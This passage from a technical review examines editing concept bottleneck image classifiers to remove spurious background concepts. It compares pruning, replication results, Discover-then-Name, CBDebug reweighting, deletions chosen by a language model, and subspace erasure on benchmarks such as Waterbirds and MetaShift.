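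The comparison has to match the sparsity of the model in use. De Santis and colleagues' own model, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the backbone and uses a multimodal language model to name and label them. On CUB, it was more accurate than the version with random words when three to five concepts accounted for most of a prediction, but about equally accurate when ten or more did.

Kumar and colleagues also recommend checking that a removal method does not make a clean classifier start using the concept. A tester could do this by training a bottleneck on images in which the background is unrelated to the bird, deleting "water" and repeating the paired test. In the beak example, deleting "water" from the layer with the corrective weight would fail this check.

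## What happened when concepts were deleted without retraining

Published experiments on frozen models compare accuracy before and after an edit, usually on photographs in which the shortcut no longer holds. They don't change the background behind the same object. The experiments date from 2022 to 2024, so they are early evidence, and researchers have tried to repeat only some of them.

### Ten changes of company in MetaShift

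Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested pruning in ten scenarios built from MetaShift. In each scenario, one of five classes always appears with the same concept in the training images and with a different one in the test images. In table(dog), for instance, tables appear with dogs in the training images and with cats in the test images, and the researchers prune "dog" for the class "table".

On average, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6% with pruning alone and to 75.0% when the remaining weights were also renormalised. Fine-tuning the model on images from the test domain gave 85.9%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that a simple edit achieves almost half the gain of fine-tuning. The results for the separate scenarios are more mixed:

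| Training images | Test images | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and renormalised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed with dog | Bed with cat | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 92.0% |
| Bed with cat | Bed with dog | 68.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Table with dog | Table with cat | 52.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Table with cat | Table with dog | 66.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Table with books | Table with dog | 60.0% | 58.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
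| Table with books | Table with cat | 62.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Car with dog | Car with cat | 71.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| Car with cat | Car with dog | 62.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Cow with dog | Cow with cat | 77.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Keyboard with dog | Keyboard with cat | 62.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |

Pruning alone lowered accuracy in three scenarios and left it unchanged in two. The accuracies in the pruned column average 67.7%, about a percentage point below the 68.6% in the paper's summary, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

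These accuracies seem to cover only the class whose context changed. Eight of the ten rows contain only multiples of 2%, as they would with 50 test images each, and the other two fit 39 images of cars and 36 of cows. If these counts are right, pruning alone corrected a net 10 of 475 images, 7 of them cars in a single scenario. Pruning and renormalising together corrected 46, so renormalising accounts for 36 of those, or nearly four fifths of the gain. By the averages in the paper's summary, it accounts for about two thirds.

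Renormalising can improve predictions even when the deletion contributes nothing. Suppose the class "table" has a weight of 0.5 on "wooden top" and 0.5 on "dog". A photograph of a table with a cat scores 1.2 on "wooden top" and 0 on "dog", so the table class scores 0.6, which is lower than a rival class's 0.9. Deleting "dog" leaves the table score at 0.6. Renormalising then doubles the weight on "wooden top", which raises the table score to 1.2, and the model classifies the image correctly. Doubling that weight without deleting "dog" would have given the same score.

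Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't test random deletions, or larger weights without a deletion, in these ten scenarios. The accuracies also don't show whether the edited models began to classify photographs of stoves and computers as tables.

The hybrid model, which has an extra path around the bottleneck, gained less than the plain model. Its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 67.2% with pruning and to 71.3% with renormalising. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the extra path, but pruning alone corrected a net 9 images in the hybrid, nearly the same as the 10 in the plain model. The two models differ clearly only after renormalising, when the hybrid has gained 29 images and the plain model 46. Perhaps renormalising has less effect in the hybrid because it enlarges the bottleneck's weights but not the extra path's contribution, though the counts are too small to settle this.

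It is also unclear how well the deleted scores measured their concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned the vector for each concept from 50 pairs of images with and without it, taken from Broden instead of MetaShift. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from the theory of domain adaptation to bound the error that this can cause:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda$$

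$J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected error of the concept scores on the images to be classified, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is their expected error on the kind of images used to learn the concepts. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of images, and $\lambda$ is small if a single rule could detect the concept in both collections. $\hat{d}$ measures how different the two collections are. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell the collections apart. If the classifier does this easily, $\hat{d}$ is large, and a "dog" vector that works on Broden could still miss many of the dogs in MetaShift. A large $\hat{d}$ doesn't prove that the vector misses them, because the formula gives only an upper limit on $J_{\text{task}}$.

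### Thirty people choose what to delete

In those ten scenarios, the experimenters already knew which concept was spurious. For their user study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built nine scenarios and asked 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, to decide which concepts to delete. The models in the user study took their concept names from ConceptNet and their scores from CLIP.

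For each model, the volunteers saw the five class names and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They weren't told what the spurious companion was, and they saw no accuracies until they had finished all nine scenarios. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

Average accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random from the same ten lowered it to 60.4%. A greedy procedure, which used test images to find the most helpful deletion at each step, reached 74.0%. All 30 volunteers improved the average over the nine scenarios, but only eight improved every scenario.

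The table shows the plain post-hoc CBM, with the spurious companion in brackets:

| Affected class | Unedited | Random deletion | Volunteers | Greedy deletion | All five classes, unedited | All five classes, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed (dog) | 72.0% | 64.7% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Keyboard (cat) | 52.0% | 41.2% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 74.8% | 80.2% |
| Bed (cat) | 70.0% | 67.7% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
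| Couch (cat) | 68.0% | 70.1% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Painting (lamp) | 58.0% | 57.9% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| Pillow (clock) | 74.0% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| Television (fireplace) | 42.0% | 42.8% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| Fork (tomato) | 60.0% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 68.5% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Car (snow) | 62.0% | 65.1% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 76.8% | 79.9% |

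The volunteers' average is higher than the unedited model's in every scenario, though by less than five points for paintings, televisions and forks. The keyboard scenario accounts for 30% of the total gain. The study included 270 editing sessions but only nine trained models, so it provides more evidence about differences between people than between models.

The last two columns address one of the doubts about the earlier experiment. Averaged over the nine scenarios, overall accuracy across the five classes rose from 80.3% to 82.2%. That is about a fifth of the gain on the affected class, as one would expect if accuracy on the other four had hardly changed. The volunteers' edits therefore helped the model recognise keyboards without causing more mistakes elsewhere.

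Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the affected class to 82.4%, but accuracy across all five classes ended at 79.9%, slightly below that of the unedited model. The claim that the volunteers achieved about half the gain of fine-tuning is true only for the affected class.

Because the random deletions serve as a control, this is the best evidence that the choice of concepts matters. However, the volunteers may not have deleted the spurious companion itself. The keyboard model distinguishes beaches, buses, airplanes, keyboards and birds, and its concepts are parts, kinds, properties and materials of those five things, so "cat" is probably not among them. The cats in the training photographs may instead have given "keyboard" a positive weight on some concept listed for birds, such as "animal", which the volunteers could see didn't belong. If so, they weakened the shortcut by deleting a concept that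 the model used in place of "cat".

The weights were presumably also renormalised after each deletion, although the paper describes these edits only as pruning. CLIP similarities are usually positive, even when the named thing isn't in the picture. Deleting a concept with a positive score and a positive weight can only lower the score of its class, so without renormalising, it could not make the model recognise keyboards it had missed. Yet accuracy on the affected class rose in all nine scenarios.

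The hybrid model improved from 64.2% to 73.6%, almost as much as the plain one, so the extra path hindered it much less than in the first experiment.

### A replication without the gains

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated both experiments. They confirmed that post-hoc CBMs roughly keep the original network's accuracy and don't need labelled concepts, but they could not reproduce the benefits of editing.

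| Experiment | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, known spurious concept | 86.37% | 86.39% pruned, 86.38% pruned and renormalised |
| User study | 82.2% | 73.3% by users, 74.1% at random, 74.7% greedy |

The MetaShift models in the replication started about 20 points higher than those in the original, possibly because Midavaine and colleagues measured accuracy on all five classes. That would shrink a gain on one class to a fifth of its size, but a gain of 9.3 points would still appear as 1.9 points, not 0.01. Their models may instead have relied less on the companion before the edit, which would have left less for it to correct.

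The user study is harder to explain, because even greedy deletion, which uses the test images to pick the concept whose removal helps most, lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. This could happen if all ten concepts were useful. It would also be expected if CLIP-based concepts were deleted without renormalising, because accuracy on the affected class then cannot rise, whoever chooses the concepts. If so, the results of the two user studies differ more because of renormalising than because of people's ability to spot spurious concepts.

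Midavaine and colleagues list missing details and code among their difficulties. The original paper is inconsistent about the MetaShift experiment. It names a ResNet50 backbone in the main text and a ResNet18 in the appendix, and gives both 50 and 100 as the number of training images per class. The original gains can't be taken as typical of post-hoc CBMs, though the replication doesn't prove that editing never works.

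### Five edits among a thousand classes

Editing a few weights in a large classifier can have little effect on its accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues made five weight edits to their ImageNet Label-free CBM, which corrected 38 predictions and introduced 17 errors. The net gain of 21 correct predictions across 50,000 validation images raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%.

These edits targeted particular mistakes and didn't delete a shortcut. Success on the images they were calculated to correct doesn't show whether they generalise, so the 17 predictions they spoiled are the main useful evidence.

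### Bird and background concepts on Waterbirds-100

The clearest success comes from *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), which first finds recurring patterns in CLIP's image features and then names them. The method isn't strictly a language-generated bottleneck, because no language model writes the concept list, but a user edits its concepts in the same way.

The patterns come from a sparse autoencoder, as in PCBM-ReD, trained on a large collection of captioned images. It turns the 1,024 CLIP features $a$ of an image into 8,192 concept scores $\phi(W_E^\top a)$, where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The training minimises

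$$\lVert W_D^\top \phi(W_E^\top a) - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert \phi(W_E^\top a) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the features from the scores, and the second keeps the scores sparse. Each concept has its own vector in $W_D$. Rao and colleagues name the concept after whichever of the 20,000 most common English words has the CLIP text embedding most similar to that vector.

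This order of work avoids one problem with language-generated lists, which can contain concepts that the backbone doesn't detect. It also means that a score of zero marks a concept as inactive, so deleting a concept amounts to treating it as inactive in every image.

A concept's name is only the nearest word in the vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the concepts for two kinds of bridge were renamed after Prague and Lisbon, cities with well-known bridges. Two concepts can also share a name. One "tree" concept responded to Christmas trees and another to trees in fields, so a user who wanted to delete "tree" would have to find both.

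Rao and colleagues tested deletion on Waterbirds-100, a stricter version of Waterbirds in which every landbird in the training images is on land and every waterbird is on water. They trained a sparse final layer and kept only the five largest weights for each class, which left ten concepts. By hand, they classed "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks" as bird concepts and the other five, including "forest", "beach", "canoeing" and "landing", as non-bird concepts. "Landing" is ambiguous because it could refer to a jetty or to ducks landing.

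They ran two edits, one deleting the five non-bird concepts and the other deleting the five bird concepts:

| Test images | Before | Bird concepts only | Non-bird concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

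Deleting the non-bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 57.5% to 71.3%. This is better evidence than the MetaShift results for two reasons. First, accuracy rose for both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, whereas a shift in the balance between the classes would have helped one group and hurt the other. Second, deleting the same number of concepts but leaving only the non-bird ones had the opposite effect. The model then misclassified more than 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, which suggests that the non-bird concepts did encode information about the background.

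Some of the background's influence remained after the first edit. Before it, the model recognised landbirds 27.3 percentage points less often on water than on land, and waterbirds 35.8 points less often on land than on water. Deleting the concepts cut these gaps to 10.2 and 20.1 points, reductions of about 63% and 44%.

Any remaining spurious signal probably comes from the concepts that were kept, because the final layer has no other inputs. For example, the "gull" score may be higher when the picture includes sea. Rao and colleagues expect spurious correlations in CLIP to persist in their model's concepts, and they found a "plane" concept that was active for a picture of an airport terminal. In a 2025 reproducibility study, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman and colleagues found that many active neurons didn't seem to match their assigned names.

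The design also made deletion easier than usual, because Rao and colleagues had cut each class to five concepts before the test, which removed most of the scores that could have stood in for "beach" or "forest". With 30 weights per class, a user would have more to sort through, and information about the background could remain in more places. Enouen and Galhotra later found that removing concepts without retraining can lower the worst group's accuracy.

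## Retraining the model after a deletion

Enouen and Galhotra argue that removing a concept is not enough on its own, because the remaining concepts may still carry information about the background and the model may perform badly without "water". The workshop version of their paper, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, attributes these problems to incomplete or entangled concept encoders.

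Refitting the final layer without "water" addresses only the second problem, by allowing the beak and the feet to receive larger weights. It can make the first problem worse, because the background still predicts the label in the training photographs. Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug (Concept Bottleneck Debugger), therefore changes the training data before the refit so that the background predicts the label less well.

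### How CBDebug works

A deleted concept, such as water, no longer contributes to the class scores, but its score still indicates which training images contain it. For each training image $i$, CBDebug collects the scores of all the deleted concepts in a vector $v_i$ and uses them as labels, so nobody has to inspect the images.

Next, CBDebug gives each image a weight, using an existing technique called permutation weighting:

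1. Pair each image's vector $v_i$ with its class label $y_i$. In these pairs, water and waterbirds go together.
2. Make a copy of the pairs and shuffle the class labels, which breaks the link.
3. Train a classifier $\eta$ to estimate the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy.
4. Give each image the weight

$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

For an ideal classifier, this weight is the frequency of the combination in the shuffled copy divided by its frequency in the original data, or $p(y)\,p(v)/p(y,v)$. Take the earlier set of 100 photographs, with 90 birds on their usual background, and suppose that the "water" score is a simple and correct yes or no:

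| Photographs | Original count | Average count after shuffling | $\eta$ | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Waterbird on land | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird on land | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |

In the weighted set, water is equally common behind both kinds of bird, so it no longer helps predict the label. Fitting the final layer to this set therefore does not favor the combination of "hooked beak" and "seabird" that recovers the background over the combination that isolates the beak.

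The real weights are less tidy. Enouen and Galhotra give the average weight in each Waterbirds group for one randomly chosen user. The last column below applies the formula to the group sizes, with the true background in place of $v$:

| Group | Training images | Average weight in CBDebug | Weight that would break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
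| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

CBDebug's weights greatly weaken the correlation between bird type and background but don't remove it. In the original data, 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds are on water. With the weights, these shares become about 61% and 12%. CBDebug splits the data into five parts so that it can compute each image's weight with classifiers that weren't trained on that image. Using ten parts instead raises the average weight of waterbirds on land slightly, from 7.1 to 8.3.

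The formula also implies that reweighting can't help in two cases. First, if the "water" score followed the bird instead of the background, every waterbird would score "yes" and every landbird "no", so all 100 photographs would get the same weight of 0.5 and reweighting would change nothing. Second, reweighting can't help if the training set has no images that break the spurious correlation. Waterbirds-100 has no waterbirds on land, and the table(dog) scenario has no tables without dogs, so there are no such images to give more weight.

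Augmentation, the third step, could help in such cases because it creates exceptions. CBDebug subtracts each image's weight from the largest weight, rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1, and raises them to a power $\gamma$, usually 2, to get the probability of altering each image. In the set of 100 photographs, this probability is 1 for the 90 common combinations and 0 for the 10 rare ones. For a post-hoc CBM, CBDebug alters an image by picking one of the deleted concepts at random and blending in a generated picture of it. The blend is 75% original and 25% generated picture, and the label stays the same. A waterbird on a lake might be overlaid with bamboo, which weakens the link between waterbirds and water, but presumably it could also be overlaid with a beach, which would not weaken that link.

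Finally, CBDebug retrains the model on the weighted and altered images. In a post-hoc CBM, it refits only the final layer and keeps the backbone and concept vectors frozen.

### Six users and two kinds of model

Enouen and Galhotra recruited six computer science graduate students, who each marked spurious concepts in post-hoc CBMs for two tasks, Waterbirds and a cats-and-dogs version of MetaShift. In the MetaShift task, the spurious attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Each task had three trained models, with two students assigned to each model. The students knew that the researchers had deliberately included potentially spurious concepts in the concept list.

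The lists combined a general vocabulary of textures, objects and scenes with task-specific concepts. For Waterbirds, the task-specific concepts came from the CUB attributes, so that list isn't language-generated. For MetaShift, GPT-4o wrote them, and the researchers pruned them by hand.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the six sessions, or over the three models for the original. "Ordinary retraining" means deleting the concepts and refitting the final layer on the unweighted, unaltered images.

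| Post-hoc CBM | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5 ± 1.3 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 92.9 ± 0.4 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal only | 61.2 ± 18.8 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 89.0 ± 4.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Ordinary retraining | 66.9 ± 2.8 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 93.1 ± 0.7 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| Reweighting only | 80.0 ± 8.0 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 93.1 ± 0.4 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
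| Augmentation only | 64.5 ± 4.8 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 92.6 ± 1.7 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 73.6 ± 6.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 93.4 ± 1.0 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Removing the concepts without retraining roughly halved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and lowered it by more than ten points on MetaShift. Ordinary retraining recovered the lost accuracy, but it improved on the original model by only 7.4 points on Waterbirds and not at all on MetaShift. CBDebug doubled the original model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 51.9%, which is still poor for a choice between two classes.

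Most of that gain comes from reweighting. On Waterbirds, augmentation alone left worst-group accuracy unchanged, and reweighting alone did slightly better than the full method. That difference means little, because a standard deviation of about 15 points over six sessions leaves the average uncertain by about 6 points. By the same measure, the lead of reweighting and the full method over ordinary retraining looks real. Enouen and Galhotra say that the results for post-hoc CBM are highly sensitive to initialisation and chance in training, and that readers should interpret the effect sizes accordingly.

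They ran the same comparison on PIP-Net, a prototype network whose concepts are recurring image patches instead of phrases. Here removal helped slightly:

| PIP-Net, worst group | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Retraining PIP-Net updates the whole network, so the remaining concepts can change and start to encode the background. That might be why ordinary retraining lost part of the gain from removal, although the differences are about as large as the standard deviations. Some of CBDebug's gain can also be achieved without a user. Learning from Failure, a method that estimates which images go against the bias from the course of training, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift.

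### Why removal made the post-hoc models worse

Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the size of the concept set explains the contrast. Their post-hoc CBMs used roughly 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net used 100 to 200. With so few concepts, the post-hoc model may have relied on the dominant shortcut and ignored features of the birds, so it had little else to use once the users deleted the shortcut.

Deletion may instead have unbalanced the class scores, a simpler explanation that also fits the numbers but that the paper doesn't test. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) notes that CLIP's similarities for a given concept and dataset typically lie between about 0.1 and 0.3. Deleting a concept with a positive weight for waterbirds, such as "lake", therefore lowers the waterbird score of every photograph, with or without a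 lake. Unless the user's deletions lower the landbird score by about as much, the model will classify most birds as landbirds.

This would explain why the results of removal vary so much. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation of average accuracy rose from 1.3 to 18.8 points, as one would expect if some edits shifted the balance toward one class, some toward the other, and some hardly at all. The most telling result is on CelebA, where the task was to tell blonde from dark hair. When a language model chose the deletions, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9%. A model that had only lost its evidence and was guessing would be right about half the time. To do much worse than that, it probably has to assign most people to the rarer hair colour.

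Missing evidence and unbalanced scores can both lower accuracy after a deletion. Refitting only the constant of each class takes little compute and could separate the two causes. If accuracy recovers, unbalanced scores caused the drop. If it doesn't, the remaining concepts or their weights are inadequate.

A recent result also suggests that removal without retraining can work if the model keeps its scores in balance. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, replace the linear final layer with two layers of Choquet integrals, a kind of weighted average that allows for interactions. Each unit computes

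$$\mathcal{C}(u) = \sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l} \big( b_{j,l} \min(u_j, u_l) + c_{j,l} \max(u_j, u_l) \big)$$

from concept scores $u_j$ that lie between 0 and 1. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. To delete a concept, the user sets every first-layer weight that involves it to zero, including the pairwise ones, and the model rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again. The output of each unit therefore keeps its range. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the paper reports, this performs on par with methods that need group labels or retraining.

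Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same rescaling remedy, and in both cases it enlarges the weights of any substitutes, such as "a lake". But the design makes these substitutes easier to find, because it tends to group correlated concepts in the same unit, where a user can see them together.

### "Water" in place of "lake"

Enouen and Galhotra list the five leading concepts for each class before and after retraining. In the original Waterbirds model, the waterbird concepts included "harbor" and "lake", and the landbird concepts included "forest" and "tree". After ordinary retraining, the waterbird concepts included "water", and the landbird concepts included "bamboo", which appears in many of the landbird backgrounds. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" among the leading cat concepts after the deletion. Both concepts indicate that the photograph was taken indoors.

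In post-hoc CBM, the backbone and the concept vectors are frozen, so retraining changes the weight on "water" but not any photograph's "water" score. The paper's statement that retraining on biased data can cause the correlations to "leak back into the model's representations" therefore can't be literally true for post-hoc CBM.

The results in the table therefore look like substitution by concepts still on the list, not leakage. "Water" and "bamboo" belong to the general vocabulary used to build the model. Users saw only the concepts that the model relied on, so they would not have seen "water" if the sparse layer had given all the weight to "lake" and "harbor". In that case, a user could have prevented this substitution by deleting every background concept in the full vocabulary, whether or not it had a weight.

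Leakage could still occur through the remaining concepts. "Green primary color" is also new to the landbird list after ordinary retraining. It names the colour of a bird, but CLIP may well score it higher when there are leaves behind the bird.

After CBDebug, the leading Waterbirds concepts are all parts or shapes of birds, such as "duck-like body" and "hawk-like body". Enouen and Galhotra take this as evidence that the method removes the dependence on the background. The concept lists are weaker evidence than the worst-group accuracy, because three of the five waterbird concepts are "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". These are odd features for identifying a waterbird, so their scores may reflect something other than the features named.

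The CelebA lists show more clearly how little a reader can learn from concept names. The spurious attribute is gender, and the original model used "male face" for dark hair and "female face" for blonde hair. Both were gone after ordinary retraining, yet worst-group accuracy was only 22.2%. The leading concepts for dark hair were now "building", "counter", "ceiling", "eyebrow" and "pillar". None mentions gender, and only "eyebrow" has much to do with a person's head. CBDebug reached 51.3%, but its list for dark hair still contains "granite", "mirror" and "house" alongside "Dark color". A user could not tell from these lists which model treats blonde men more fairly.

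### A language model as the judge

In the CelebA runs, GPT-3.5-turbo selected the concepts to delete. Its instructions defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label because of bias in the data. It received the concept's name and a one-line description of the task, and answered "spurious" or "not spurious" with a short reason. Enouen and Galhotra used GPT-3.5-turbo on four datasets, including ISIC, a skin lesion dataset whose shortcuts include rulers, ink markings and dark corners. ISIC has too many groups for worst-group accuracy, so the last column gives AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance.

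| Deletions by GPT-3.5-turbo | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, worst group | ISIC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Removal only | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Ordinary retraining | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting only | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
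| Augmentation only | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
| CBDebug | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

When GPT-3.5-turbo chooses which concepts to delete, the pattern is the same as with human users, but more extreme on Waterbirds. GPT-3.5-turbo deleted more concepts than the students did on average. This may be why removal alone left the worst group with an accuracy of 2.5%, and why reweighting, which used more deleted scores, did slightly better than with the students' choices. With three models per dataset, neither difference is certain.

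CBDebug's gains on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, the gain only moved the model from worse than chance to slightly better than chance. Augmentation again seems to contribute little on Waterbirds, since raising $\gamma$ reduces the number of altered images, and the highest value tested, 10, gave the best worst-group accuracy, 62.5%.

A language model can evidently replace the user on these benchmarks, where the right answer depends on separating the object from its surroundings. But the instructions already define surroundings as irrelevant, which would be wrong for a classifier of places.

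Human users don't supply a stable standard either. On the post-hoc CBMs, two students who judged the same model agreed on average 51.4% of the time for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift. With PIP-Net's image patches, agreement was 97.9% and 82.4%. Enouen and Galhotra point out that retraining can still work well when agreement is low, but they list as a limit that the method depends on accurate and consistent feedback, and they warn that adversarial feedback could undo the gains. The other limit they name, mentioned earlier, is that users judge a concept for the whole task and not class by class.

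### Approximating a retrained model

Retraining takes time, particularly if the concept layer has to be trained again as well. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the retrained model would look like without training it. Let $M$ be the set of deleted concepts and $c_i$ the concept labels of image $x_i$. The target is the concept layer that best predicts the other concepts,

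$$\hat{g}_{-M} = \arg\min_{g'} \sum_{j \notin M} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_C^{\,j}\big(g'(x_i), c_i\big)$$

followed by the final layer that best predicts the labels $y_i$ from its scores,

$$\hat{f}_{-M} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}_{-M}(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

where $L_C^{\,j}$ is the loss for concept $j$ and $L_Y$ the loss for the label.

The estimate uses influence functions, a tool from statistics for predicting how a fitted model changes when part of its data changes. At the end of training, the average slope of the loss is zero. Deleting a concept changes the loss, so the slope at the old weights is no longer zero. Dividing the slope by the curvature of the loss tells how far the new minimum is likely to be. If the slope for a single weight is 0.6 and the curvature is 3, the weight should fall by 0.2. For the whole final layer, the update is

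$$\bar{f} = \hat{f} - H^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{f} L_Y\big(\hat{f}(\bar{g}(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures and $\bar{g}$ is the concept layer after a similar update. A model with fewer concepts has fewer weights, which would make this subtraction impossible. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the deleted concepts in place with scores fixed at zero. Since the final layer is linear, a score of zero adds nothing, and the method can drop the unused weights at the end.

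In the experiments, Hu and colleagues deleted concepts at random, including one of the ten clinical features for knee X-rays and ten of the 112 bird attributes in CUB:

| Dataset | F1, retrained | F1, estimated | Minutes, retrained | Minutes, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 0.845 | 0.840 | 258.8 | 2.4 |
| CUB | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87.2 | 0.6 |
| CelebA | 0.378 | 0.376 | 355.9 | 2.5 |

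The estimates come very close to the retrained models and take about 1% of the time that retraining takes. The paper's text gives 22% to 30%, which doesn't match these figures. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same edit.

Matching a retrained model closely is the right goal for saving time, but not necessarily for removing a shortcut. Retraining uses the same biased photographs, so if it would shift weight from "lake" to "water", a good estimate of the retrained model will too. If Enouen and Galhotra had used a perfect estimate instead of ordinary retraining on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy would have been the same 33.2%. Tests that delete random concepts also can't show whether the method removes a shortcut, because those concepts aren't known to be spurious. In principle, one could add CBDebug's image weights to the loss and estimate the model retrained with them,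 but Hu and colleagues don't try this.

The method also assumes a concept label for every training image. In a language-generated bottleneck, CLIP similarities would have to serve as these labels. The method would also help less in that setting, because Label-free CBM fits each concept neuron separately on a frozen backbone. Deleting "water" therefore leaves the other neurons unchanged, and only the final layer needs to be refit.

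### Erasing the background before it reaches the concepts

Instead of deleting one score, a user could remove the background from the embedding from which the model computes all the scores. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, proposed such a method, JSE, for ordinary classifiers. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that encode the background, JSE replaces the embedding $f(x)$ with

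$$\tilde{f}(x) = (I - VV^\top) f(x)$$

which has no component along any of these directions. The paper doesn't apply this to concept bottlenecks, but the consequence follows from the linear algebra. A concept score is $v_c \cdot f(x)$, so the erasure takes the background directions out of every concept vector at once. In the beak example, "hooked beak" would change from $0.9b + 0.4w$ to $0.9b$, "seabird" from $0.6b + 0.8w$ to $0.6b$, and "water" from $0.1b + 1.0w$ to $0.1b$. No refitted layer could rebuild $w$ from these scores.

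The difficulty is finding $V$, because a classifier trained to recognise the background tends to use the bird as well, as the discussion of probes showed. JSE tries to avoid this by looking for both at the same time:

1. Train two linear classifiers on the embedding together, one for the background and one for the bird, and require their directions to be perpendicular.
2. Project out the bird direction and repeat, until no direction that mainly encodes the bird is left. The background direction found at that point should be free of the bird.
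3. Project this background direction out of the embedding and start again, to find further background directions.
4. Stop when a new direction predicts the background no better than always guessing the more common one, or predicts the bird better than the background.

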